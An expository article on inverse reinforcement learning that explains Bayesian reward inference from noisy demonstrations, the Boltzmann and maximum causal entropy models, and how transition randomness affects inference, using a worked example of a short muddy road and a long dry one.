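# Reward uncertainty from noisy demonstrations in inverse reinforcement learning

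## Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of using recordings of an agent's behaviour to work out what it wants. The agent might be a driver, a helicopter pilot or a mouse in a maze. A reward function represents what the agent wants by assigning a number to each situation it can be in. The problem is called "inverse" because in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program starts with a reward function and learns behaviour that collects as much reward as possible.

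Some researchers infer a reward because they want to know the reward itself. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives the motives of mice in a maze as an example. Others want a machine that performs a task well, and they infer the reward because nobody can write it down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, distance from the car ahead, distance from pedestrians and the curb, and perhaps a mild preference for the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but neither felt able to state these trade-offs with confidence. Engineers in that position often adjust a reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

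Demonstrations rarely determine the reward completely. The remaining uncertainty matters most when someone has to choose between two courses of action based on those demonstrations.

### Rewards, policies and values

The usual model of an agent's situation is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of

- a set of states, the situations the agent can be in;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$;
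- a reward function $R(s)$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at most 1, which shrinks later rewards, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ times its face value;
- a distribution of starting states.

"Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Some papers attach the reward to a state and an action together, which makes no real difference to the theory. The notation is more confusing, because *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses $\beta$ for the discount factor, while most work on inverse reinforcement learning uses it for how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions.

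A policy $\pi$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Follow a policy once, add up the discounted rewards along the way, and the total is the return of that run. Another run of the same policy can have a different return, because the transitions involve chance and the policy may too. The value of the policy is the average over all such runs:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t R(s_t) \;\middle|\; s_0 = s\right].$$

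The Q-value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity except that the agent first takes action $a$ in state $s$, then follows $\pi$. An optimal policy has the highest value attainable from every state. When no policy is named, the Q-value is $Q^*$, which assumes optimal behaviour after the first action. The difference in $Q^*$ between two actions is therefore the value the agent loses by choosing the worse one now and acting optimally afterwards. Tasks that end after a fixed number of steps don't need a discount, and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines their value and Q-value as plain expected sums of reward up to the last step.

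Optimal Q-values obey a recursion, the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

Because Q-values are defined recursively, the reward of a distant state affects the Q-value of an action taken now, so a single observed action can be evidence about states the demonstrator never reached. For example, a driver who leaves the motorway early may be avoiding something ten miles ahead. The recursion also makes inference laborious, because working out what behaviour a candidate reward implies ordinarily requires solving the whole planning problem for that candidate.

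### The inverse problem

In the standard setting for inverse reinforcement learning, the learner (the program that infers the reward) knows the states, actions, transition probabilities, discount factor and starting distribution, but not the reward. It also has demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of states and actions from a demonstrator who acts on that reward. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the task as finding the reward that best explains this behaviour.

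Behaviour is evidence about a reward only if we assume some account of how rewards lead to behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024) call this account a behavioural model in *Partial Identifiability And Misspecification In Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the strictest such model, the demonstrator always takes an optimal action. In the Boltzmann model, a common looser one, every action has a nonzero probability, and an action is exponentially more likely the higher its Q-value.

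Even with a behavioural model in hand, a separate unknown reward for every state is a great deal to ask of the data. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells, which would mean 16,384 unknown numbers. They cut this down by describing each state with a short list of known features, $\phi(s)$, and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them:

$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s).$$

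On the grid, the features indicated which of 64 large blocks a cell belonged to, so there were 64 unknown weights. In the driving problem, a feature might indicate whether the car has just hit another car, or whether it is in the middle lane. The weights $w$ are the trade-offs that the two authors could not state.

Linear rewards also make values simple. For a policy $\pi$, averaged over starting states,

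$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, w \cdot \phi(s_t)\right]$$
$$\phantom{V(\pi)} = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t)\right] = w \cdot \mu(\pi).$$

The weights come outside the average because they are the same at every step and on every run. The remaining average, $\mu(\pi)$, is the vector of feature expectations, which gives the average discounted total of each feature under the policy. Computing $\mu(\pi)$ requires knowledge of the environment but not of the reward, so for a learner that has this knowledge, only $w$ is unknown. The difference in value between two policies is $w \cdot (\mu(\pi_1) - \mu(\pi_2))$.

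This depends on someone having listed the right features. The learner cannot find any part of the true reward that the features don't capture. Abbeel and Ng prove that, for their own method, the resulting loss grows at most in proportion to the largest amount of reward that the features miss in any single state.

### Where the problem came from

Control engineers posed a version of the inverse reinforcement learning problem decades before machine learning researchers took it up. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) asked which criterion functions would lead to a given optimal policy under given constraints, and solved some simple cases. Rudolf Kalman formulated inverse optimal control in 1964. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, regard inverse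 optimal control as essentially the same problem as inverse reinforcement learning, though the two research communities have stayed somewhat apart and use different methods.

Stuart Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, partly for use in computational models of human and animal behaviour. According to Arora and Doshi, he also argued for learning rewards instead of copying behaviour, because a small change in the environment, such as in how often actions fail, can make a copied policy useless, while the reward still applies and the machine can use it to make a new plan.

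Two years later Andrew Ng and Russell published *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, which gave three methods for recovering a reward. It also described a problem they called degeneracy: a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal. The extreme case is the reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy has value zero and is therefore optimal. To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell selected one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from the alternatives. This is a sensible heuristic, but the demonstrations provide no evidence for the selected reward over the others. The problem also remains with large samples. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell's 1998 paper with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward.

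Abbeel and Ng avoided the difficulty in 2004 by giving up on recovering the reward. Suppose a policy $\pi$ has feature expectations within a distance $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, $\mu_E$, and that the weight vector has length at most 1. Then

$$|w \cdot \mu(\pi) - w \cdot \mu_E| \;\le\; \|w\|\,\|\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\| \;\le\; \epsilon,$$

whatever $w$ happens to be. A machine that meets the same features in the same amounts does about as well as the demonstrator under every reward of this kind, including the true one. Their algorithm searches for such a policy, and they state plainly that the weights it produces on the way need not be the demonstrator's. It is a neat result, and for many purposes it is enough. What it guarantees is rough parity with the demonstrator in the environment of the demonstrations. It gives no help in judging whether some other policy would be better than a fallible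 demonstrator's, or what to do after the environment changes and the old feature expectations are out of reach. For those questions the weights matter again.

### Why one best guess is not enough

Much of the applied work since then has estimated a single reward and planned with it. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues list route-finding in Google Maps and vehicles in heavy traffic among the successes. They also see two problems with the practice. Several rewards may explain the same behaviour equally well however many demonstrations there are, and any actual set of demonstrations is limited, which adds uncertainty. A planner given only one set of weights has no information about this uncertainty. If those weights penalise some hazard too little, the planner will accept more of the hazard wherever that makes it slightly faster. Bayesian methods keep the alternatives by computing a posterior, which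 is the probability of each candidate reward given the demonstrations.

The uncertainty that matters most is about which policy is better, and by how much. Doubling every reward weight doubles every value but leaves the optimal policy unchanged, while two rewards that agree nearly everywhere can lead to quite different behaviour. Arora and Doshi conclude that the distance between an estimated reward and the true one is a poor measure of success, and that the value lost by acting on the estimate is a better one. Bajgar and colleagues (2025) draw the same distinction in more practical terms. Once a learner has established that one action is worse than another in some state, it can choose correctly there even if its estimates of the rewards involved remain very uncertain.

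### A short road and a long road

Bajgar, Gould and colleagues illustrate their task with a small grid containing mud, water and lava, where the learner does not know the reward for each terrain. The mud alone is enough to show why inferring rewards from behaviour is difficult.

A traveller at a fork can take a short road of 2 steps or a long road of 4. Each step has a reward of $-1$, and rewards are not discounted. The short road passes a muddy patch, and with probability $p = 0.3$ the traveller slips into it once, which adds $-m$ to the total reward. The long road has no mud. The learner is given all of this except $m$, and its prior assigns equal probability to $m = 0$, $5$ and $20$.

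In the notation above there are two features, steps and mud, with weights $w = (-1, -m)$. The feature expectations are $(2,\ 0.3)$ for the short road and $(4,\ 0)$ for the long one. Since the fork is the only choice the traveller makes, the value of each road is also the Q-value of choosing it. The short road is worth $-2 - 0.3m$, the long road $-4$, and the difference, short minus long, is

$$D = 2 - p\,m = 2 - 0.3m.$$

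| Cost of mud, $m$ | Value of short road | Value of long road | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −4 | 2 |
| 5 | −3.5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 20 | −8 | −4 | −4 |

The two roads are equally good when $m$ is about 6.7. A learner that must reduce its uncertainty to one number could use the middle candidate, 5, and take the short road. It could equally reasonably use the average, about 8.3, where $D$ is −0.5, and take the long one. The route therefore depends on which summary the learner uses. With either number alone, the learner also loses the information that the short road is better under two of the three candidates and much worse under the third.

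Suppose a local who knows how bad the mud is comes to the fork while the learner watches. If locals never erred and chose exactly as the model assumes, one observation would show the learner which road to take. The learner could conclude that $m$ is 20 if the local took the long road, and that it is not 20 if the local took the short one.

Real demonstrations leave the reward uncertain for several reasons. Demonstrators err, and a local in a hurry may take the short road even when the penalty for mud, $m$, is 20. The environment is also random, so a traveller may end up in the mud after a good choice or arrive clean after a bad one. Data are scarce, and the number of demonstrations that Abbeel and Ng prove sufficient for their method quadruples each time the permitted error halves. Different rewards can produce the same behaviour, as $m = 0$ and $m = 5$ do for a local who never errs, and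 some changes to a reward, such as potential shaping, leave behaviour the same in every state. Finally, the learner's model of the demonstrator may be wrong. A local who believes that the chance of slipping is 0.05 will take the short road at $m = 20$ without any error of choice, but a learner that assumes the local knows the true chance, 0.3, will conclude that the penalty for mud is small.

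## What a demonstrator's errors hide and reveal

How much a learner should infer from seeing one local take the long road depends on how often locals choose badly. A learner that assumes they never err immediately concludes that $m = 20$, while one that assumes they err constantly infers almost nothing. Most Bayesian work on the problem falls between these extremes and uses the Boltzmann model, in which a mistake is less likely the more reward it loses.

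### The Boltzmann likelihood

Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this assumption into a formula. If the reward is $R$, the demonstrator takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,a)\right)}{\sum_b \exp\left(\beta\, Q^*_R(s,b)\right)},$$

where $Q^*_R$ is the optimal Q-value under $R$ and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ all actions are equally likely, and as $\beta$ grows the probability concentrates on the best one. Dividing the probabilities of two actions cancels the denominator:

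$$\frac{P(a \mid s, R)}{P(b \mid s, R)} = \exp\left(\beta\,[Q^*_R(s,a) - Q^*_R(s,b)]\right).$$

The demonstrator's choice probabilities depend on Q-values only through their differences. At $\beta = 1$, an action with a Q-value 1 below the best action's is about 2.7 times less likely to be chosen than the best action, and one with a Q-value 4 below is about 55 times less likely.

Ramachandran and Amir also assume that the demonstrator is trying to collect reward, as opposed to exploring, and follows the same policy throughout, whatever happened earlier. Given the reward, each choice is then independent of the others, and the likelihood of a whole data set $D = \{(s_1,a_1), \dots, (s_k,a_k)\}$ is a product. Bayes' rule combines it with the prior $P(R)$, the probability that the learner gave each reward before seeing any data:

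$$P(R \mid D) \;\propto\; P(R) \prod_{i=1}^{k} P(a_i \mid s_i, R).$$

The denominator of the likelihood is easy to drop by mistake, but it has to stay because it depends on the reward. Ramachandran and Amir absorb it into an overall constant in their statement of the posterior, while Brown and Niekum (2017) write it out in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. At the fork, the long road is worth $-4$ whatever $m$ is, so without the denominator a trip along it would have the same likelihood under all three candidates and the learner would learn nothing from it. The trip is evidence only because the denominator includes the short road, which the local turned down.

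### One trip at the fork

With two actions the likelihood depends only on the difference in value between the roads, $D = 2 - 0.3m$:

$$P(\text{short} \mid m) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta D}}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the three likelihoods after a trip on the long road are 0.119, 0.378 and 0.982. Since each candidate has the same prior of one third, dividing each likelihood by their sum, 1.479, gives the posterior. The same steps give the posterior after a trip on the short road.

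| Cost of mud, $m$ | Probability of taking the short road | Posterior after one "long" | Posterior after one "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.881 | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.622 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

After a trip on the long road, a third of the probability stays on candidates under which that trip was a mistake. Most of that third is on $m = 5$, where the long road is worse by only 0.5, and much less is on $m = 0$, where it is worse by 2. A trip on the short road is stronger evidence against $m = 20$, because under that candidate the short road is worse by 4.

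This result depends partly on the equal prior. If the learner had started with 0.1 on $m = 20$ and 0.45 on each of the others, the same trip on the long road would have raised $m = 20$ only to 0.31, and $m = 5$ would have been the most probable value at 0.53.

Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different kinds of problem. A uniform prior suits a learner with no prior knowledge of the reward. A Gaussian or Laplacian prior, both of which peak at zero, suits problems where most states have rewards near zero. For planning problems, with a few goal states and many indifferent ones, they propose a Beta distribution with most of its probability near the two ends of the range. They also tried a more specific prior in simulated adventure games, where an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. This prior assumed that similar states have related rewards. For example, whether a door is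 locked stops mattering once the agent has the treasure. The learner recovered the rewards considerably better with this prior than with a uniform or Gaussian one.

More data usually weaken the influence of the prior, but only where the candidates predict different behaviour. A perfect local takes the short road at both $m = 0$ and $m = 5$, so even after a thousand short trips, the odds between those two candidates are the same as in the prior. Methods without an explicit prior still need some way to choose between such candidates. Ramachandran and Amir prove that when the demonstrator's policy is optimal and fully known, the heuristic that Ng and Russell published in 2000 returns the most probable reward under a Laplacian prior. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, read this as showing that the heuristic implicitly assumes a sparse reward,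 one that is negligible in most states.

### Errors as evidence about size

When the local sometimes errs, the learner can distinguish a mud penalty of $m = 0$ from one of $m = 5$. At $\beta = 1$, the local takes the short road on about 88% of trips if $m = 0$ and about 62% if $m = 5$. If the learner sees six trips on the short road and four on the long one, its posterior on $m = 5$ is about 0.93, with nearly all the rest on $m = 0$.

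The learner starts with 1.58 bits of uncertainty about $m$, where one bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The first trip by a perfect local removes 0.92 bits on average, and later trips remove no more. The first trip by an erring local removes only 0.46 bits on average, but four trips remove 0.96, which is more than the perfect local can ever provide, and further trips eventually remove all 1.58. Errors therefore make each trip less conclusive about which road is better, but the learner can infer from their frequency how much better it is.

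Nor does the learner need a short list of candidates. If the long-run share of short trips is $f$, the likelihood can be inverted:

$$D = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \frac{f}{1-f}.$$

A share of 70% gives $D \approx 0.85$ at $\beta = 1$, so $m \approx 3.8$. Rawat and Rust explain that economists use the same relation to estimate people's preferences from their choices. The ratio between the probabilities of two choices identifies the difference between their Q-values, but not the Q-values themselves.

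*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) proves an extreme version of this result. The example has one state and two actions. One action has a reward of 0 and the other has an unknown reward $\theta$, any whole number from 1 up to some limit. A perfect demonstrator always takes the rewarded action, so its behaviour contains no information about $\theta$. A Boltzmann demonstrator takes it with probability $1/(1 + e^{-\beta\theta})$, which is different for every $\theta$, so the policy determines $\theta$.

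The proof concerns the demonstrator's exact policy, but a learner who sees only a finite number of choices may wait a long time to see a mistake. At $\beta = 1$ and $\theta = 10$, the first mistake comes after about 22,000 choices on average. The same problem arises in the road example if the locals rarely make mistakes. With $\beta = 10$, a local for whom mud costs 5 takes the long road about once in 150 trips, and until that happens the learner can barely tell $m = 5$ from $m = 0$. If $\beta$ is close to 0, locals choose almost at random under every candidate, so the useful errors occur at intermediate values of $\beta$.

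Chan and colleagues also tested whether errors help with realistic amounts of data. They generated 20 random MDPs, each with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 candidate rewards, simulated demonstrators with various kinds of irrationality, and computed the exact posterior from 3, 15 or 30 steps of behaviour. With 30 steps, a Boltzmann demonstrator with $\beta = 10$ led to a higher posterior probability for the true reward than a perfect demonstrator did. All but one of the other irrationalities also led to better inference than the perfect demonstrator at some setting, and a small gridworld gave similar results. However, many settings made inference worse, and the learner always knew the exact type and strength of the demonstrator's irrationality.

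That knowledge makes the errors informative. A local who takes the worse road on 10% of trips, however much worse it is, would take the short road 90% of the time at both $m = 0$ and $m = 5$, so the errors would contain no information about size. The learner can infer value differences from error rates only because the Boltzmann model relates the two. If real demonstrators' errors depend on value differences in some other way, the learner will still produce precise but incorrect estimates of size.

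### Why $\beta$ and the scale of the reward cannot be separated

The likelihood contains only the product $\beta Q^*$, so doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves every choice probability unchanged. Suppose one demonstrator has $\beta = 1$ and rewards of $-1$ for a step and $-5$ for mud, while another has $\beta = 0.1$ and rewards of $-10$ and $-50$. They have the same choice probabilities in every environment, so no record of their choices could show that the first may be more careful and the second may care more about the outcome.

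The two-road example hides this by fixing the penalty for a step at 1, which makes steps the unit of reward. Even then, the inferred $m$ depends on $\beta$. If locals take the short road on 62% of trips, $m = 5$ with $\beta = 1$ and $m = 0$ with $\beta = 0.25$ fit equally well. A fork between two dry roads would resolve this ambiguity, because their values differ by a known number of steps, so the error rate would give $\beta$. The one-state example of Chan and colleagues has no such reference point, so a learner who didn't know $\beta$ could recover only the product $\beta\theta$.

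Most papers treat $\beta$ as known. Bajgar and colleagues note this about related work and then do the same. The value matters a good deal because a higher assumed $\beta$ makes the learner more confident, as *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves.

One way to fix the unit of reward is to set $\beta = 1$ and let the weights take any size, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026) does, though it writes the model in terms of the temperature, $1/\beta$. A difference of 1 between two actions' Q-values then means that the demonstrator is $e \approx 2.7$ times as likely to take the better action, and a difference of 3 means about 20 times as likely. This gives the unit a clear meaning in terms of behaviour, but a long weight vector may now mean that the demonstrator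 cares a lot, chooses carefully, or both.

Brown and Niekum instead require the absolute values of the weights to add up to 1 ($\|w\|_1 = 1$). They want to bound regret, and without some limit on the scale of $w$, rescaling it could make a policy's regret arbitrarily large or small.

| Cost of mud, $m$ | Weights with a step fixed at $-1$ | $D$ | Weights with $\lVert w \rVert_1 = 1$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
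| 0 | (−1, 0) | 2 | (−1, 0) | 2 |
| 5 | (−1, −5) | 0.5 | (−0.17, −0.83) | 0.08 |
| 20 | (−1, −20) | −4 | (−0.05, −0.95) | −0.19 |

The sign of $D$ stays the same, so each candidate still favours the same road, but its size changes by a different factor in each row. To keep the behaviour the same, $\beta$ would have to be 1 in the top row, 6 in the middle row and 21 in the bottom row. But a learner normally uses one $\beta$ for every candidate. With $\beta = 1$, a trip on the long road now gives a posterior of 0.10, 0.42 and 0.48 instead of 0.08, 0.26 and 0.66. Normalising the weights while holding $\beta$ constant is therefore a substantive assumption about which demonstrators err more.

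The choice of unit also changes which mistake looks worst. With the reward for a step fixed at $-1$, the largest possible regret at the fork is 4, from taking the short road when $m = 20$. With normalised weights, that mistake has a regret of only 0.19, and the worst mistake is taking the long road when $m = 0$, with a regret of 2. Averaging regret over a posterior, or finding its largest plausible value, means adding or comparing such numbers across candidate rewards. The result therefore depends on the unit, and the demonstrations cannot settle which unit is right.

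### Two kinds of softmax

A softmax is the formula that turns values into Boltzmann probabilities. Two families of models apply it to different values, and they differ in their explanation of why a demonstrator would take the worse action.

Ramachandran and Amir apply the Boltzmann formula to the optimal Q-values, $Q^*$. Rawat and Rust describe this as treating random choice as optimisation error. The demonstrator knows what each action is worth but sometimes picks the wrong one. The model is odd because $Q^*$ assumes that the demonstrator will act perfectly from the next step onwards, while the formula predicts errors there too. Some authors avoid this by using the values of the demonstrator's own imperfect policy. Chan and colleagues do so when they simulate Boltzmann demonstrators, and Chan and van der Schaar (2021) do so in the likelihood they use in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement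 Learning*.

Maximum causal entropy models, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2010, apply the softmax to "soft" Q-values. In these models the demonstrator maximises reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably. The bonus in each state is $1/\beta$ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. The resulting recursion resembles the Bellman equation:

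$$Q^{\text{soft}}(s,a) = R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_{a'} \exp\left(\beta\, Q^{\text{soft}}(s',a')\right).$$

The only change is that a log-sum-exp replaces the hard maximum. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as a "soft" maximum. It is always larger than the true maximum, and the excess is greater when several actions are nearly as good as the best. Soft Q-values are therefore raised most for actions that lead to states with many good options. As $\beta$ grows, the excess disappears and the two models agree, so the choice between them matters most for the noisiest demonstrators.

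The ordinary and soft models also agree at the fork, because the traveller has no choices left afterwards. Now suppose the long road divides halfway into two equally good branches. Its ordinary value is still $-4$, but at $\beta = 1$ its soft value rises by $\ln 2$ to about $-3.31$. If $m = 5$, the soft model's predicted share of short trips falls from 62% to 45%. A learner who sees 62% short trips and assumes the soft model will therefore infer that $m$ is about 2.7, while the ordinary model gives 5.

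Which model's prediction is more sensible depends on whether the branches are really different routes. Rawat and Rust criticise the ordinary model for making paths with fewer branches more probable than others with the same total reward. If all three routes were worth $-4$, the ordinary model would give the short road a probability of one half and each branch of the long road a quarter, whereas the soft model would give each route a third. Equal shares seem right if the branches really differ, but if they only pass on either side of a hedge, there seems little reason for the split to make people more likely to take the long road.

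Ziebart's derivation selects the most random policy that still matches the demonstrator's feature expectations, which avoids assuming more about the behaviour than the data require. The entropy can then be understood as the observer's ignorance, and the demonstrator need not want to be unpredictable. Skalse and Abate offer a psychological reading, in which the entropy bonus represents a preference for plans that survive mistakes. For example, a traveller who might miss a connection may reasonably prefer a direct train to a slightly faster route with several changes. Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about entropy as such.

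They prefer an explanation from economics, where John Rust (one of the two authors) had already developed a model with the same softmax in 1987. In this dynamic discrete choice model, nobody makes a mistake. At each choice, the person sees a private adjustment to the reward of every action, which the researcher never sees, and takes the best action with the adjustments included. For example, a local might take the long road today because a friend lives along it. If the adjustments are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those of the maximum causal entropy model, and the entropy bonus equals the average benefit of the private adjustments. This also explains the preference for having options later, since a person with more options is more likely to find one that suits the day.

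Choice data cannot distinguish the entropy bonus from the private adjustments, because both produce the same choice probabilities. The data can distinguish soft Q-values from ordinary ones, but only if the features restrict the reward. If the reward can take any value for each state and action, either model can reproduce any policy that gives every action some probability. Rawat and Rust report that an early maximum entropy model correctly predicted nearly 80% of held-out taxi routes in Pittsburgh, but that accuracy doesn't show whether the drivers' unusual routes were mistakes.

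The same observed choices can reflect errors or private reasons, and the difference can determine whether a machine improves on the demonstrator. At the original fork with $m = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, a machine that always takes the short road earns $-3.5$ on average. If the locals' long trips are errors, the locals earn about $-3.69$, so the machine does better by 0.19. If the locals have private reasons for the long trips, they earn about $-3.03$ once those reasons are counted, so the machine does worse by 0.47.

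## How random transitions affect the inference

Noise at the fork comes from both the locals' errors and the mud. Travellers slip on three in ten trips along the short road, however carefully they chose it. A learner at the roadside sees both the choice and its outcome, but the two are very different as evidence.

### Known transition probabilities cancel

Suppose a local takes the short road and comes out covered in mud. It is tempting to conclude that this person doesn't mind mud much. But the local chose the road before slipping, and everyone on it has the same 0.3 chance of a slip. The probability of a recorded trajectory $\tau$ is a product of three kinds of factor,

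$$P(\tau \mid R) = \rho(s_0)\; \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)\; \prod_t P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states. Only the action probabilities depend on the reward. Write $C$ for the product of all the other factors. Bayes' rule then gives

$$P(R \mid \tau) = \frac{P(R)\; C \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R)}{\sum_{R'} P(R')\; C \prod_t P(a_t \mid s_t, R')},$$

and $C$ cancels. Bajgar and colleagues leave the transition and starting probabilities out of their likelihood for this reason.

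At the fork with $\beta = 1$, a muddy trip on the short road has likelihood $0.3 \times 0.881$ if $m = 0$, $0.3 \times 0.622$ if $m = 5$ and $0.3 \times 0.018$ if $m = 20$. For a clean trip, 0.7 replaces 0.3. Either way, the posterior probabilities of the three values of $m$ are 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01, the same as when the learner saw only the choice.

The cancellation requires that the learner knows the transition probabilities and that they are the same under every candidate reward. It also applies only to the outcome itself. If the local swears after slipping, the swearing is evidence about $m$, though the Boltzmann model doesn't include it. More usefully, random transitions can add evidence by taking demonstrators to states they would have avoided, because their actions there count as evidence in the ordinary way. For example, a local who gets muddy and walks back for clean boots reveals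 a preference that they would have had no occasion to show if they had stayed clean.

### What a choice can reveal

The slip probability $p$ cancels as the probability of an outcome, but it remains in the Q-values. The difference in value between the roads is $D = 2 - pm$. If $p = 0$, then $D = 2$ whatever the mud penalty $m$ is, because nobody ever reaches the mud. Locals then take the short road on 88% of trips under every candidate, so the learner could not infer anything about $m$ from any number of trips.

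| Chance of slipping, $p$ | P(short) if $m=0$ | if $m=5$ | if $m=20$ | Roads equal at | Average information from one trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 | never | 0 bits |
| 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.50 | $m = 20$ | 0.10 bits |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.02 | $m \approx 6.7$ | 0.46 bits |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.05 | 0.00 | $m = 2$ | 0.63 bits |

A choice mostly shows whether the penalty is above or below the break-even point, $2/p$. When a slip is certain, one trip separates $m = 0$ from the rest well but hardly distinguishes 5 from 20, since locals avoid the mud in both cases. At $p = 0.3$, the choice identifies $m = 20$ better. So a learner would learn more from seeing locals at both forks than from seeing twice as many trips past only one, at least if the locals rarely err.

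The transition probabilities also determine how the learner gets from behaviour to a reward. Choices depend on the reward only through Q-values, and Bajgar and colleagues exploit this by inferring the Q-values first. They then recover the reward by turning the Bellman equation round:

$$R(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a').$$

If locals take the short road on 62% of trips, $D$ is 0.5 whatever the slip probability $p$. The mud penalty $m$ inferred from $D$ does depend on $p$. It is 5 if $p = 0.3$ and 15 if $p = 0.1$.

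### The 2008 model and its repair

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) presented an influential method that treats this second role of chance incorrectly. The method uses the highest-entropy distribution over whole paths that matches the demonstrator's average feature counts. When transitions are deterministic, this makes the probability of a path proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

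For random transitions they multiplied this by the probability of the transitions along the path. They were open about the approximation, which assumes that "transition randomness has a limited effect on behavior". An action's probability then depends on the average of the *exponentiated* reward over outcomes. At the fork with $\beta = 1$, the two roads get the weights

$$\text{short: } e^{-2}\left(0.7 + 0.3\,e^{-m}\right), \qquad \text{long: } e^{-4}.$$

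However bad the mud is, it can reduce the short road's weight by at most 30%, because muddy trips account for only 30% of that weight and the mud doesn't affect the weight of the clean trips.

| Cost of mud, $m$ | P(short), 2008 model | P(short), expected reward inside the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

The 2008 model predicts that at least 84% of travellers take the short road even if the mud is lethal. A learner using this model could barely distinguish the candidates. If 62% of locals took the short road, no positive penalty would fit that share.

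*Maximum Causal Entropy IRL in Mean-Field Games* (2024) points out that the path distribution with the highest entropy may not respect the known transition probabilities. The 2008 approximation has this problem at the fork. At $m = 5$, its distribution over whole trips gives a traveller on the short road a 0.3% chance of slipping instead of 30%, as if travellers could choose whether to slip. The problem can also be described by splitting the entropy of a trajectory into a part from the transitions and a part from the actions, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does. Maximising the total favours policies that seek out unpredictable surroundings, and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the unwanted part from the transitions "bonus entropy".

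*Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) starts from the observation that a future state cannot influence an earlier action if the demonstrator does not yet know it. It therefore corrects the model by maximising only the entropy of the actions, each conditioned on what the demonstrator had seen by then. The solution is the soft Bellman recursion given earlier, which averages the *values* of the next states before applying the exponential. The short road is again worth $-2 - 0.3m$, and the model produces the right-hand column of the table.

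They also prove that the resulting predictions have the smallest worst-case log loss when states become known one at a time, a guarantee that the 2008 approach lacks. Their helicopter experiment is weaker evidence for the repair. The new method learned well from five deliberately imperfect demonstrations of hovering, but they compared it with a margin-based planner, not with the 2008 model. The flaw did not affect the 2008 paper's best-known result, on the routes of Pittsburgh taxi drivers, because the road network in that study was a deterministic MDP.

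### Luck in the feature counts

Causal entropy corrects the model's predictions, but the usual way of fitting the model is still sensitive to chance. It adjusts the weights until the expected feature counts match the counts in the recorded trips, and those recorded counts depend partly on luck.

Suppose five locals in a row take the short road and none of them slips. The probability of five short trips without a slip is $0.7^5 \approx 0.17$, so this is not especially strange. The five choices are good evidence that the penalty for mud is small. With $\beta = 1$ and equal priors, the posterior is 0.85 on $m = 0$, 0.15 on $m = 5$ and practically nothing on $m = 20$.

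Suppose a learner keeps the penalty for a step at 1 and chooses $m$ so that the expected amount of mud matches the amount in the demonstrations. The expected number of slips per trip is $0.3 \times P(\text{short} \mid m)$, which is 0.26 if $m = 0$, 0.19 if $m = 5$ and 0.005 if $m = 20$. The locals met no mud, so the best match is $m = 20$, and if the learner could consider any value of $m$, the estimate would go to infinity. This happens because the five locals walked straight towards the mud but were lucky, so their mud count is the same as that of people who would take any detour to avoid it.

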